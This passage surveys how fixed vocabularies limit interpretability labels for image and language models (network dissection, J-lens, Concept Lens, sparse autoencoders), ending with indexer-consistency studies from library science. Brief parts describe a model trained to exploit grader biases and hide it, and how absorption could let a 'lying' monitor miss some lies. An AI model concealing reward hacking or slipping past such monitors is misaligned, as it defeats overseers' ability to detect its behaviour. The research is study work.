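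Rao and colleagues used the 20,000-word list to name the units of their SAE. The list contains only single words, so it leaves out common names such as "Christmas tree". Two units that were both named "tree" responded to different things, and when Rao and colleagues added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list, each unit received one of the new names. When they instead deleted "tree", the units were named "ornaments" and "branches". These names are related to the missing word, as "prague" and "lisbon" were when they replaced "bridge", but someone searching the labels for trees would not find either unit. Rao and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

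Rao and colleagues also asked 22 people to judge 15 of the SAE's units. Some units had a poor name even though their pictures shared an obvious theme. Rao and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may be the cause, but they did not try better terms for those units.

### Changing the pictures

Labels also change when researchers keep the same network and method but switch to another annotated dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a scene-recognition network, once with ADE20k, which consists of scenes, and once with Pascal, which has many more animals. Both datasets are parts of Broden. Of the 123 neurons labelled with both, 60 got very different labels.

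| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant |
| 435 | runway | airplane |
| 239 | pool table | horse |
| 384 | washer | bicycle |
| 257 | tent | bus |

The choice of collection is harmless in the first two rows, but in the other three it would give a reader a completely different idea of the neuron. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, with each collection revealing one of the two, because the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other.

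They found the same thing with a method that explains a network's answers instead of its neurons. Using concepts from ADE20k, the method explained the answer "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards. Using concepts from Pascal, it explained the same answer by playthings and roads, which it seems to have chosen only because it had to choose something.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. But the two collections also have different concept lists, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Oikarinen and Weng tested the two factors separately. With the list fixed at 20,000 words, similarity to the correct name was 0.37 with CIFAR-100's small pictures, 0.39 with Broden's and 0.53 with ImageNet's, which most closely resemble the network's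 training data. In their tests, the choice of pictures mattered about as much as the choice between Broden's concepts and the 20,000 words.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the model's training data. This is sensible, but few such datasets are annotated, which is why many researchers use Broden.

In a study with 125 participants, they also tested how many concepts a person can handle in one explanation. People who checked a picture for 8 concepts recognised 72% of those present, compared with 57% for people who checked for 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. This limits the length of an explanation but not of the list behind it, since a program can search 20,000 terms and report three. It is still a reason not to make up for a short list by combining its concepts into ever longer explanations.

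### Letting the user write the list

CLIP-Dissect needs no outlines because it ignores where a concept appears in the image. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, by Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin, keeps location and uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model to draw the outlines. Such a model can recognize things it was not specifically trained to find. The user types a list of terms, and the model labels each pixel with the term that fits best. The method then searches as before for combinations of up to three terms joined by AND, OR and AND NOT.

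La Rosa and Gilpin divide each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and label each range separately. On a scene-recognition network, the model's outlines gave about the same scores as human ones. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones, and the labels covered only 21% and 18%, respectively, of the area where neurons responded most strongly. The label "basket" covers 20% of the woven-pattern neuron's active area, so it would not stand out in these results.

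The advantage of writing one's own list is clearest in a network that identifies bird species, for which there were no suitable human outlines. A researcher who depends on human outlines has to use some other collection. La Rosa and Gilpin tried this with ADE20k's rooms and streets, and one of the bird network's labels was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The average in that range was 0.052, so a label with no bearing on birds had a score about six times the average. In a sense the label is accurate, since the neuron did respond to pool tables in those pictures. It just tells nobody what the neuron does when the network looks at birds. ("Pool table" also appears among the odd labels in the studies by Mu and Andreas and Ramaswamy and colleagues, both of which used ADE20k's annotations. None of the three explains why.)

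They then recruited 100 people online to rate labels from three methods, the third of which used a segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts. They excluded three people who finished suspiciously fast. Participants rated from 1 (none) to 5 (all) how many of a label's concepts were aligned (visible in the neuron's active areas), precise (neither too broad nor too narrow) and relevant to the network's task.

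| Network | Source of the outlines | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Model with a fixed list | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Model with the user's list | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | People (ADE20k pictures) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Model with a fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Model with the user's list | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

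The large difference is in relevance for the bird network, where the user's list scored 4.30 and the borrowed pictures 1.51. The precision scores for birds are more worrying. The fixed list put "bird" in every label, which is useless for a network that only sees birds, yet participants rated its labels almost as precise as ones that named species and colours, even when the highlighted areas showed only heads or wings. People seem reluctant to mark down a label that is true but too broad. Small differences in the study are hard to interpret because each method's labels came from different neurons, so nobody compared two labels for the same neuron.

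La Rosa and Gilpin also measured how much the labels changed when a model, rather than people, drew the outlines, keeping the scene network, pictures and list of terms the same. From the weakest range to the strongest, the two sets of labels shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. Agreement in the weak ranges means little, because both methods tend to assign stock labels there. Agreement was lowest in the strongest range, which matters most for understanding a neuron.

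Some of the disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin sorted the disagreements by how the two labels were related in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and by how often the labels occurred in the same pictures. Granularity affected 12% of all the concepts. A third of these had a common broader term in WordNet, and the rest were pairs like "mountain" and "hill", which nearly always occur together. For another 17%, the two labels occurred together in more than half of the pictures, and for 19% they did so less often or never. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these last two groups, 36% of the concepts, to the list's lack of a term for what the neuron responded to.

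If that is right, missing concepts caused about three times as many disagreements as granularity did. But the figure is an interpretation, because two labels that seldom occur together might both be poor substitutes for a missing term, or one might be a mistake by the segmentation model. Telling which would require adding the supposedly missing term and checking whether both methods assigned it.

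La Rosa and Gilpin added a missing term to the list in a worked example. A neuron in the scene network had the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. They looked at its pictures, thought that it responded to shop windows, and found that the list had no such term. After they added it, the program included it in the label and the IoU rose. A bad suggestion would have done little harm, because the search discards terms that fit worse than the ones it has. But the repair depended on a person recognising what the pictures had in common, so it can't be made for a neuron whose pictures suggest nothing to the user.

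The user also cannot avoid the problem by entering the whole dictionary. With 10,000 terms, a single 512 by 512 pixel image would need 2.6 billion scores, or about 10 gigabytes of memory.

A short list causes another problem here that it did not cause with human outlines. Broden's annotators could leave an area unlabeled, but the segmentation model must give every pixel a term from the list. Suppose the list has no better term for the woven mats and chairs, so the model labels 600 more of the neuron's active pixels "basket". "Basket" now covers 1,100 pixels and shares 800 with the neuron, so its IoU rises from 0.15 to 0.62. The label is as wrong as before, but its score would now convince almost anyone. Catch-all terms such as "background" and "other" reduce the problem, but only with some segmentation models.

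La Rosa and Gilpin also report that these models handle patterns badly. Their developers train them on phrases like "a photo of a" followed by the name of an object. Such phrases suit objects like chairs and cats better than patterns like stripes or weaves, but changing the phrase makes the outlines worse. So adding "woven pattern" to the list might not be enough to label the neuron correctly.

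## Reading language models through tokens and learned features

The methods for image models all needed a list of concepts that somebody had written or chosen. A language model has a built-in list, the tokens it reads and writes, which are words or fragments of words. Its developers fix this list before training. Researchers can describe an activation by the tokens it makes the model more likely to write, or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of features from the activations. Neither approach requires anyone to guess the concepts beforehand, but a token list has no entry for most phrases, and a learned dictionary has none for many rare concepts.

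### Reading an activation as tokens

At each position in a text, every layer $\ell$ of a language model produces an activation, $a_\ell$. The model multiplies the final layer's activation by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which has one row per token. This gives every token a score, which the model uses to choose the next token. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the layers in between did nothing. This works fairly well late in the network, but earlier activations encode information differently, and the highest-scoring tokens are often meaningless.

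Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which records how much each number in one list changes when someone nudges each number in another. The J-lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial a_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial a_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(a_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell a_\ell)\big).$$

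Here t is the position of the activation, t′ is the same position or a later one, and the average runs over positions in a thousand prompts. The norm step rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. With no correction (J equal to the identity matrix), the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging matters because the slopes for a single prompt mix an activation's general tendency to bring up a word with effects specific to that prompt.

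In one test, a user tells Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they have taken Tylenol and that the pain has gone. While the model is still processing the message, the J-lens gives "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the programs that grade its answers, and to conceal that it does so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions, such as simple multiplication, whereas the logit lens showed neither. Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count, but without that knowledge an auditor would have had to pick them out from ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

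### What single tokens leave out

Multiplying by $W_U$ produces only one score per token, because $W_U$ has one row per token. A better J changes which tokens rank highly but cannot add tokens to the vocabulary. The J-lens can therefore identify only concepts with single-token names, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. "Prompt injection", the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. More abstract concepts may be spread thinly over many tokens. The list of top tokens also does not show how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or from one that is reading about eight spiders. At some positions the top tokens make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token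 names, or content they failed to recognise.

Sparse combinations of token directions, typically no more than 25 at a time, account for at most 10% of an activation's variance. Much of the rest may be routine processing such as grammar, so the lens doesn't necessarily miss 90% of the model's concepts. The part that token directions capture also strongly affects what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split the direction for each item into a part that a few token directions could express, about 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

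However, a model can use a concept that does not appear in the lens, even one with a single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked it to predict that word, it got the tense right, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared within the passage. Concluding from the first J-lens output alone that the model had not registered the tense would be the mistake in premise 4 of the argument for concern.

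In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much is lost by restricting descriptions to tokens. They built directions for known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept out of ten from each method's output. The model was right for 85% of 334 topics and 71% of 119 behaviours when given a summary of the J-lens's top ten tokens, and for 93% and 86% when given descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, which writes free text. Multiple choice probably overstates how informative the tokens are, because "prompt" and "injection" would be enough to pick "prompt injection" from a list but might not suggest it to someone without one.

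### From "black" to "black hole"

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) extend the J-lens to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. In one prompt, they ask for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", which a model would normally reach by way of "black hole". At one layer, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that could equally indicate black coffee. Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" would not help much, because "hole black" has the same average.

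Concept Lens works in two stages.

1. *Propose.* The program takes tokens from the J-lens ranking, including some from far down, and treats each as the possible start of a phrase. It gives the model the original prompt and this first token, and the model completes the phrase.
2. *Score.* The program inserts each candidate phrase into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It records the activations on the sentence about Paris and subtracts what is normal there, which leaves a direction for the whole phrase. The candidate's score is the agreement between this direction and the original activation, after the J-lens has converted both.

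The second stage gives no advantage to phrases that the model generates easily. To check this stage, Gong and colleagues split each of 500 single-token words in two (such as "airport" into "air" and "port") and derived a direction from the pieces. In 98.0–99.8% of cases, this direction was closest to the J-lens's own direction for the whole word.

They then tested the full method on 2,400 prompts that, like the black hole prompt, involve an unstated phrase. They used five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and two versions of the method, one of which replaces the J-lens with the R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better. They compared both versions with Template Lens, which scores a predefined list of concepts, in this case 38,400 of them. The table shows averages over the five models.

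| Method | Target among the candidates | Target ranked in the top ten | Top ten once the target is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template Lens (predefined list) | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |

The last column shows the results after Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates and reran the scoring stage. Across the models and both versions of Concept Lens, the phrase ranked in the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, compared with 23.1–61.9% when the method had to propose it. The activation, the scoring rule and the competing candidates were unchanged. If scoring were the main problem, the correct phrase would still have ranked below wrong ones after it was added. Most of the failures must therefore come from coverage, meaning that the correct phrase was missing from the candidates.

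This comparison only makes the list longer, so it avoids a weakness in Oikarinen and Weng's test on ImageNet classes, where switching to the correct class names also removed thousands of wrong answers. The comparison is still slightly generous, because Gong and colleagues added the phrase at every layer, whereas the method may propose it at only one or two. With the J-lens on one of the models, Qwen3-14B, about 76% of the phrases the method had proposed reached the top ten, compared with 98.8% when every layer's list included the target.

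The token vocabulary still limits the first stage. When Gong and colleagues supplied the correct first token, the models completed the phrase exactly in 89.9% of cases, so the usual difficulty is probably finding that token. If the program never tries a phrase's first token, that phrase cannot become a candidate, however well it would have scored.

Gong and colleagues warn that a model may not represent the phrase that a prompt implies, since it could reach "event horizon" by association alone. To test whether concept directions affect the model's answers, they replaced one concept's direction with another's. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the top ten in 27.6–60.9% of trials, compared with at most 4.8% for random directions. Phrases can also express things that no token does. One model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself.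 For the contradictory version, Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements", although the model's answer did not indicate one.

### Why a rare concept gets no entry

An SAE has no built-in words at all. Its training objective, as before, is the rebuilding error plus a penalty of λ times the combined strength of the entries in use. A simplified case, in which every entry is a direction of length 1, shows what this does to rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs at a fraction p of positions, and each time adds to the activation a vector of length m, at right angles to everything else. Without an entry for the concept, the error is $m^2$ each time it occurs. With one, the best strength is $m-\lambda/2$, and the total cost of the occurrence falls by $(m-\lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all text, the entry is worth

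$$p\,(m-\lambda/2)^2.$$

If two concepts have the same m, one that occurs once in a million tokens is worth a thousandth as much as one that occurs once in a thousand. Entries are limited, so training assigns them to the more common concept first. A concept with m below λ/2 gets no entry, however many are available. In effect, this is literary warrant, with entries determined by the training objective instead of an editor.

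*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for features that are simply present or absent. As a dictionary grows, it learns them from most to least frequent. A common feature that varies continuously can also take up entries that would otherwise go to rare concepts, if each additional entry for it still reduces the error a little.

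Rare concepts are also slow to learn, even when the dictionary has room for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that a feature's average update in training is proportional to the feature's frequency, so the same error in a dictionary entry takes longer to correct if the feature is rare. The paper proposes a training rule that divides out this factor.

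*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learned dictionary can miss concepts the model knows. The team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Chemical elements that people often write about nearly always had an entry, and obscure ones usually did not. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working entries. A dictionary can have far fewer working entries than its nominal size. In the largest one, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

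A dictionary that lacks an entry for a concept can sometimes still express it through other entries. Entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, much as "dog or cat" could stand in for "pet". But some information is lost. The three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no combination of active entries expressed. In at least one safety audit, a dictionary lacked the decisive concept.

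Rare concepts also cause problems when researchers check a dictionary against human-written labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches dictionary entries to annotated attributes of birds. For the rare attribute of purple underparts, none of the four pictures retrieved through the match showed a bird with them.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

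Retraining an SAE can produce many different entries, though it should give the same ones if SAEs recovered a model's own concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of entries were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between dictionaries of about 33,000 entries trained on a much smaller model. When they compared nine dictionaries from the smaller model, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

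Many of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might never have come across the first concept. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, though longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of the features a model really uses.

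*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on GPT-2, a small, old language model. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable entries were active at 0.18% of positions, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded mostly to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries. Removing unstable entries did little harm to the rebuilt activations or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable entries to allow for their rarity.

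The unstable entries also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. The disagreement is therefore less alarming than it appears from Paulo and Belrose's percentages, at least for common concepts. The evidence is weaker for rare concepts, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect on predictions over ordinary text, where an entry that matters only in some unusual situation would make almost no difference.

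### Entries that split or leave holes

Changing a dictionary's size also changes how specific its entries are. A San Francisco entry in the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries became two entries in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this splitting. It can add useful detail, but the broad concept may disappear. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

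Features may keep splitting indefinitely as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tests this on small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. With a moderate penalty λ, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty it kept rising, because the SAE was splitting single features into pieces, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. Even in these small networks, then, the count depended partly on the researcher's choice of λ. The right number of features for a large language model is unknown, so researchers can't use it to check their choice.

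Absorption is harder to notice. In *Tree SAE*'s example, an entry for female names stops responding to "Lily" when another entry specialises in that name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a broad concept's entry failing to activate on part of a narrower concept that the broad one contains.

The training objective can favor a dictionary whose entry for female names does not activate on "Lily", as Shi and colleagues explain in their survey. Let $w_1$ be the direction for female names and $w_2$ an orthogonal direction for whatever is particular to Lily, both of length 1. The activation is $w_1$ for most female names and $w_1+w_2$ for Lily. A dictionary with entries $w_1$ and $w_2$ reconstructs the activation for Lily by using both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second entry is instead $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$,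 which also has length 1, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The objective therefore favors the second dictionary, which does not use $w_1$ for Lily.

Anyone who checked the label "female names" against typical examples would still think it was right. An entry labelled "lying" could likewise fail to activate on a particular sort of lie that had its own entry, and a monitor that used only the "lying" entry would miss those lies. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem because widening the dictionary is the obvious way to cover rare concepts. They caution that these rates come from comparing entries with directions fitted to human labels, and that a dictionary can differ from the expected list of concepts and still describe the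 model correctly.

Several newer designs are meant to reduce both problems. *Tree SAE* arranges entries in a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for spreading one concept over several entries.

### Assumptions about shape

Each SAE design also restricts the shapes of the concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these restrictions for common designs. In the standard design, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a network represents size along a single line from small to large, one entry can pick out "large", but no single entry can pick out "medium", because any entry that is active for all the medium things is also active for either the small or the large ones.

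TopK, another common design, keeps the k strongest entries for each activation and sets the others to zero. It can handle some concepts that a flat boundary cannot, if they lie at different angles. But fixing k in effect builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that this number varies. Some concepts take a single direction, while models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The researchers also cite work that found several directions involved in a model's refusal of harmful requests.

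They tested the designs on artificial data and real activations, and the designs missed concepts that broke their assumptions. A new design that allowed for both properties recovered concepts the others had missed. They write that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". That is too strong if it means that a mismatched concept leaves no trace, since fragments of it can appear in several dictionary entries, but someone would then have to realise that the fragments belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a more basic alternative, in which the dictionary consists of points in activation space instead of directions.

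### The case for learned dictionaries

The main defence of SAEs is that nobody chooses the entries. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. In the unfavourable experiments, researchers already had a concept and wanted to detect it or make a model express it. On 113 such detection tasks, for instance, a classifier using SAE entries did no better than one trained directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a rebuilt activation cannot contain more information than the original. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

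Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. A researcher might want to know what separates the speeches of the two parties in Congress, or what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. An SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts, which methods that need a concept to start from cannot do. For one collection of congressional speeches, the list included criticism of Congress for inaction and people named Katie or Kathryn, a concept that researchers would be unlikely to propose in advance.

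Using SAEs to find unknown concepts goes a long way toward addressing the complaint that people's expectations limit what a method can find. It helps less with rare concepts, because frequency and the sparsity penalty still determine which unexpected concepts get an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, though it may be familiar once someone sees it. In their example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it makes people click on headlines. Finding such concepts does not show that SAEs can reveal concepts for which people have no word.

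Researchers disagree about how much defenders of SAEs concede with this argument. In an online exchange that Marks reposted, a participant in the DeepMind work says that people also hoped early on that SAEs would give a crisp and ideally complete account of a model's concepts. Finding "unknown unknowns", the participant adds, "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Marks replies that the detection experiments do not really test how crisply an SAE represents concepts.

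Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a use that fits the defence. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, then look at which entries were active to learn of broader tendencies to watch for, such as the model's awareness that someone is testing it. This is difficult because many entries concern syntax or particular words, so in one experiment the researchers trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active entries of an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an entry for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model that compared the two kinds of SAE preferred the turn-averaged entries as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the turn-averaged entries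 were worse for telling one turn from nine others (74% correct, compared with 95%), because the ordinary entries often contained specific words from the text.

### Finding a concept and naming it

An SAE entry comes without a label, so discovering a concept and naming it are separate steps, and either can fail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. It contrasts this with starting from a human concept and looking for it in the network. It argues that the first approach is necessary because models may solve problems in ways people do not expect. One small network learned to do modular addition (as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only afterwards.

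A fixed vocabulary can easily return at the second step, when the entries are named. Rao and colleagues' SAE found the right units, but some got the wrong names, such as "prague" and "lisbon". Some researchers use the logit lens to name each entry by the tokens it promotes, which again restricts names to single tokens. Others have a language model describe the texts that activate an entry. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable only if its values track a single concept, defined by a description in words. By that standard, an entry that responds to something real but hard to describe counts as uninterpretable.

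Researchers can get around the limits of a describer's vocabulary by giving examples instead of descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that an example can convey a concept the describer has no words for, because it only has to be an instance of that concept. They trained a language model to write text that activates any given direction, and anyone can check the text by running it through the original model. When the model wrote eight texts for an SAE entry, at least one activated the entry 89% of the time. For 30% of the entries, the best text activated the entry more strongly than anything in a large collection of existing text. However, a labeller describing the entries in words did worse with these texts than with passages from the existing collection.

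## Disagreement between labellers, and what a good score shows

If two labellers describe the same unit differently, at least part of each label reflects the labeller and not the unit. Researchers usually check labels by comparing those that several labellers give one unit, or by testing whether a judge who knows only the label can predict when the unit responds. Librarians have used the first kind of check since the 1960s.

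### How often indexers agree

Indexing consistency is the degree to which two indexers give the same document the same terms. Suppose the first indexer assigns A terms and the second B, with c in common. The two usual measures, named after the researchers who proposed them, are

$$\text{Hooper}=\frac{c}{A+B-c},\qquad \text{Rolling}=\frac{2c}{A+B}.$$

Hooper's measure divides the number of shared terms by the number of distinct terms, so it is the IoU of the two lists. Rolling's divides twice the number of shared terms by the combined length of the lists. If one list has 8 terms, the other has 6 and they share 4, Hooper's measure gives 4/10, or 40%, and Rolling's gives 8/14, about 57%. A consistency figure therefore means little without its formula. Lists of different lengths can't score 100% on either measure. Even if all 6 terms were among the 8, Hooper's measure would give only 75%.

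The best-known study is Funk and Reid's *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983). They found 760 articles, from 42 journal issues, that MEDLINE's indexers had indexed twice, and compared the two sets of terms using Hooper's measure. The indexers were doing their ordinary work, with no test in mind. The table compares Funk and Reid's figures with those in *12 years on* for the NLM's indexing program in 2014, which cover 673,125 articles. Checktags are routine terms, such as "Humans" or "Female", that indexers consider for every article.

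| Type of term | Two human indexers | Program and human indexer |
|---|---|---|
| Checktags | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% |
| Main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| All of these | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Two trained people using the same authorised list shared fewer than half of their main headings. They agreed more on an article's central concepts than on its peripheral ones, and less when they added subheadings to narrow a heading. Articles they labelled consistently had more terms than expected for anatomy, organisms and chemicals. Articles they labelled inconsistently had more terms for techniques, psychology and health care, where the boundaries between subjects are harder to draw.

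Studies of other databases found similar results. Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues compare several studies that used the same design in *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*. A study of 60 pairs of duplicate records in PsycINFO, a psychology database, found a consistency of 50.4% by Hooper's measure and 60.8% by Rolling's. Their own study of 97 pairs from LILACS, a database of Latin American health literature, found averages of 31.6% and 43.2%.

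In the LILACS study, Hooper's measure gave an average agreement of 49.6% for secondary terms, such as the qualifiers that indexers attach to a heading. But in 43 of the 97 pairs neither indexer had assigned any secondary term, and the calculation counted those pairs as perfect agreement. The average for the other 54 pairs was 9.5%. This matters for neural networks too, because labellers can easily agree that a rare term does not apply, and a measure that gives credit for this can hide almost total disagreement about when the term does apply.

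### Whether the list itself causes disagreement

*Indexing consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) compared how two organisations had indexed the same documents using the same thesaurus, a controlled vocabulary that also records how its terms are related. Consistency was 24% in one sample and 45% in another. Reich and Biever attribute the disagreement to differences in policy, in how many terms the indexers assigned and in which concepts they chose, and to a highly specific vocabulary. Adding terms to fix poor coverage can therefore make indexing less consistent. Indexers have one more way to differ when a list has both "adipose tissue" and "abdominal fat" than when it has only the first.

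Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, built three vocabularies from the same information science terms: a plain list that redirected synonyms, a standard thesaurus, and a thesaurus that also defined every term. Fifty-four students and nine professionals each used one of the three vocabularies to index three abstracts. Average consistency was 39.5% with the plain list, 29.8% with the thesaurus with definitions, and 27.7% with the standard thesaurus.

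The evidence that definitions and a hierarchy make indexing worse is weak, and it would be surprising if they did. The averages give the nine professionals as much weight as each group of 18 students, and only three professionals used each vocabulary. The three who used the plain list agreed 55.7% of the time. Among the students, agreement was only slightly higher with the plain list (34.2%) than with the defined terms (31.9%). The safer conclusion is that definitions did not produce high agreement. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva also point out that they cannot separate disagreement about what an abstract is about from disagreement about which term expresses it.

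People agree even less when they have no list of words to choose from. Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people for the words they would naturally use for things such as computer commands and recipes. In every domain they studied, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. They estimated that if a system accepted only its designer's favourite word, users' first attempts would commonly fail 80–90% of the time. They proposed letting each thing have as many names as people use for it.

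A difference in wording between free-text labels is weak evidence of a difference in meaning. Someone who searches a million labels for one word will also miss units that a labeller described with another.

### Agreement on a poor term

Indexers can be consistent and still index badly, as the information scientist William Cooper argued in 1969 in *Is Interindexer Consistency a Hobgoblin?* They can agree on a term that no searcher would think of, and a change that makes their indexing more consistent can make the index worse. The agreement that helps a searcher is between the indexer and the searcher. According to Moreno Fernández and colleagues, most later researchers nevertheless accept that consistency is associated with quality. Funk and Reid, more carefully, say that an item has no single correct indexing and use consistency only to measure reliability.

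Poor coverage can even raise consistency. Before MeSH had a heading for abdominal fat, two careful indexers would both have filed a paper on it under "Adipose Tissue", agreeing on a heading that was too broad. With only one term on the list, consistency would always be 100%.

Cooper's objection is stronger when the labellers are copies of one language model. Suppose that two labellers each get 70% of units right, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten wrong labels. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 49% of units and agree on the same wrong label for 0.9%, so about 98% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they are copies that always give the same answer, they agree on every unit and 70% of those labels are correct, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond one labeller's answer.

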